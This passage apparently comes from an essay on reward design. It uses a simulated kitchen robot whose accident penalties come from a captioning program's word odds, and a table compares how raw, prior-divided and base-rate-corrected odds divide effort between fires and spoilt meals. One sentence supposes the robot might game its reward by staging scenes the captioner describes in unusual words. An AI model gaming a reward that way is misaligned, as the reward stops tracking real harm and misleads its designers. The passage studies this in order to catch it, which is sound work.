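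A simulated kitchen would suit such a test because its designer sets how often each accident happens. The theory already predicts how the robot should divide its effort. (The example and its numbers are the author's.) The example uses the earlier figures for the period after someone has left oil on the heat, with a fire again as bad as 50 spoilt meals and the reporting rate constant at 100. If the harm from each kind of accident is inversely proportional to the effort put into preventing it, the best ratio of effort between fires and spoilt meals is the square root of the ratio of their expected harms. The last column compares the real harm with the lowest achievable.

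| Odds that set the penalties | Fire to spoilt meal | Effort spent on fires | Real harm, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 0.0101 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Raw text odds | 1.01 | 88% | 3.0 |
| Text odds divided by the prior | 10.1 | 96% | 8.2 |
| Text odds divided by the prior, times the true base-rate odds | 0.0101 | 42% | 1.0 |

A designer can calculate this table without training a robot. Training would show whether a robot learning by trial and error divides its effort as predicted or finds an easier way to raise its reward. It might, for example, learn to produce scenes that the captioning program describes in unusual words. The test should therefore record accidents as well as rewards. It should also compare the raw score, the corrected score, and the corrected score with the base rate restored, using the same captions for all three.
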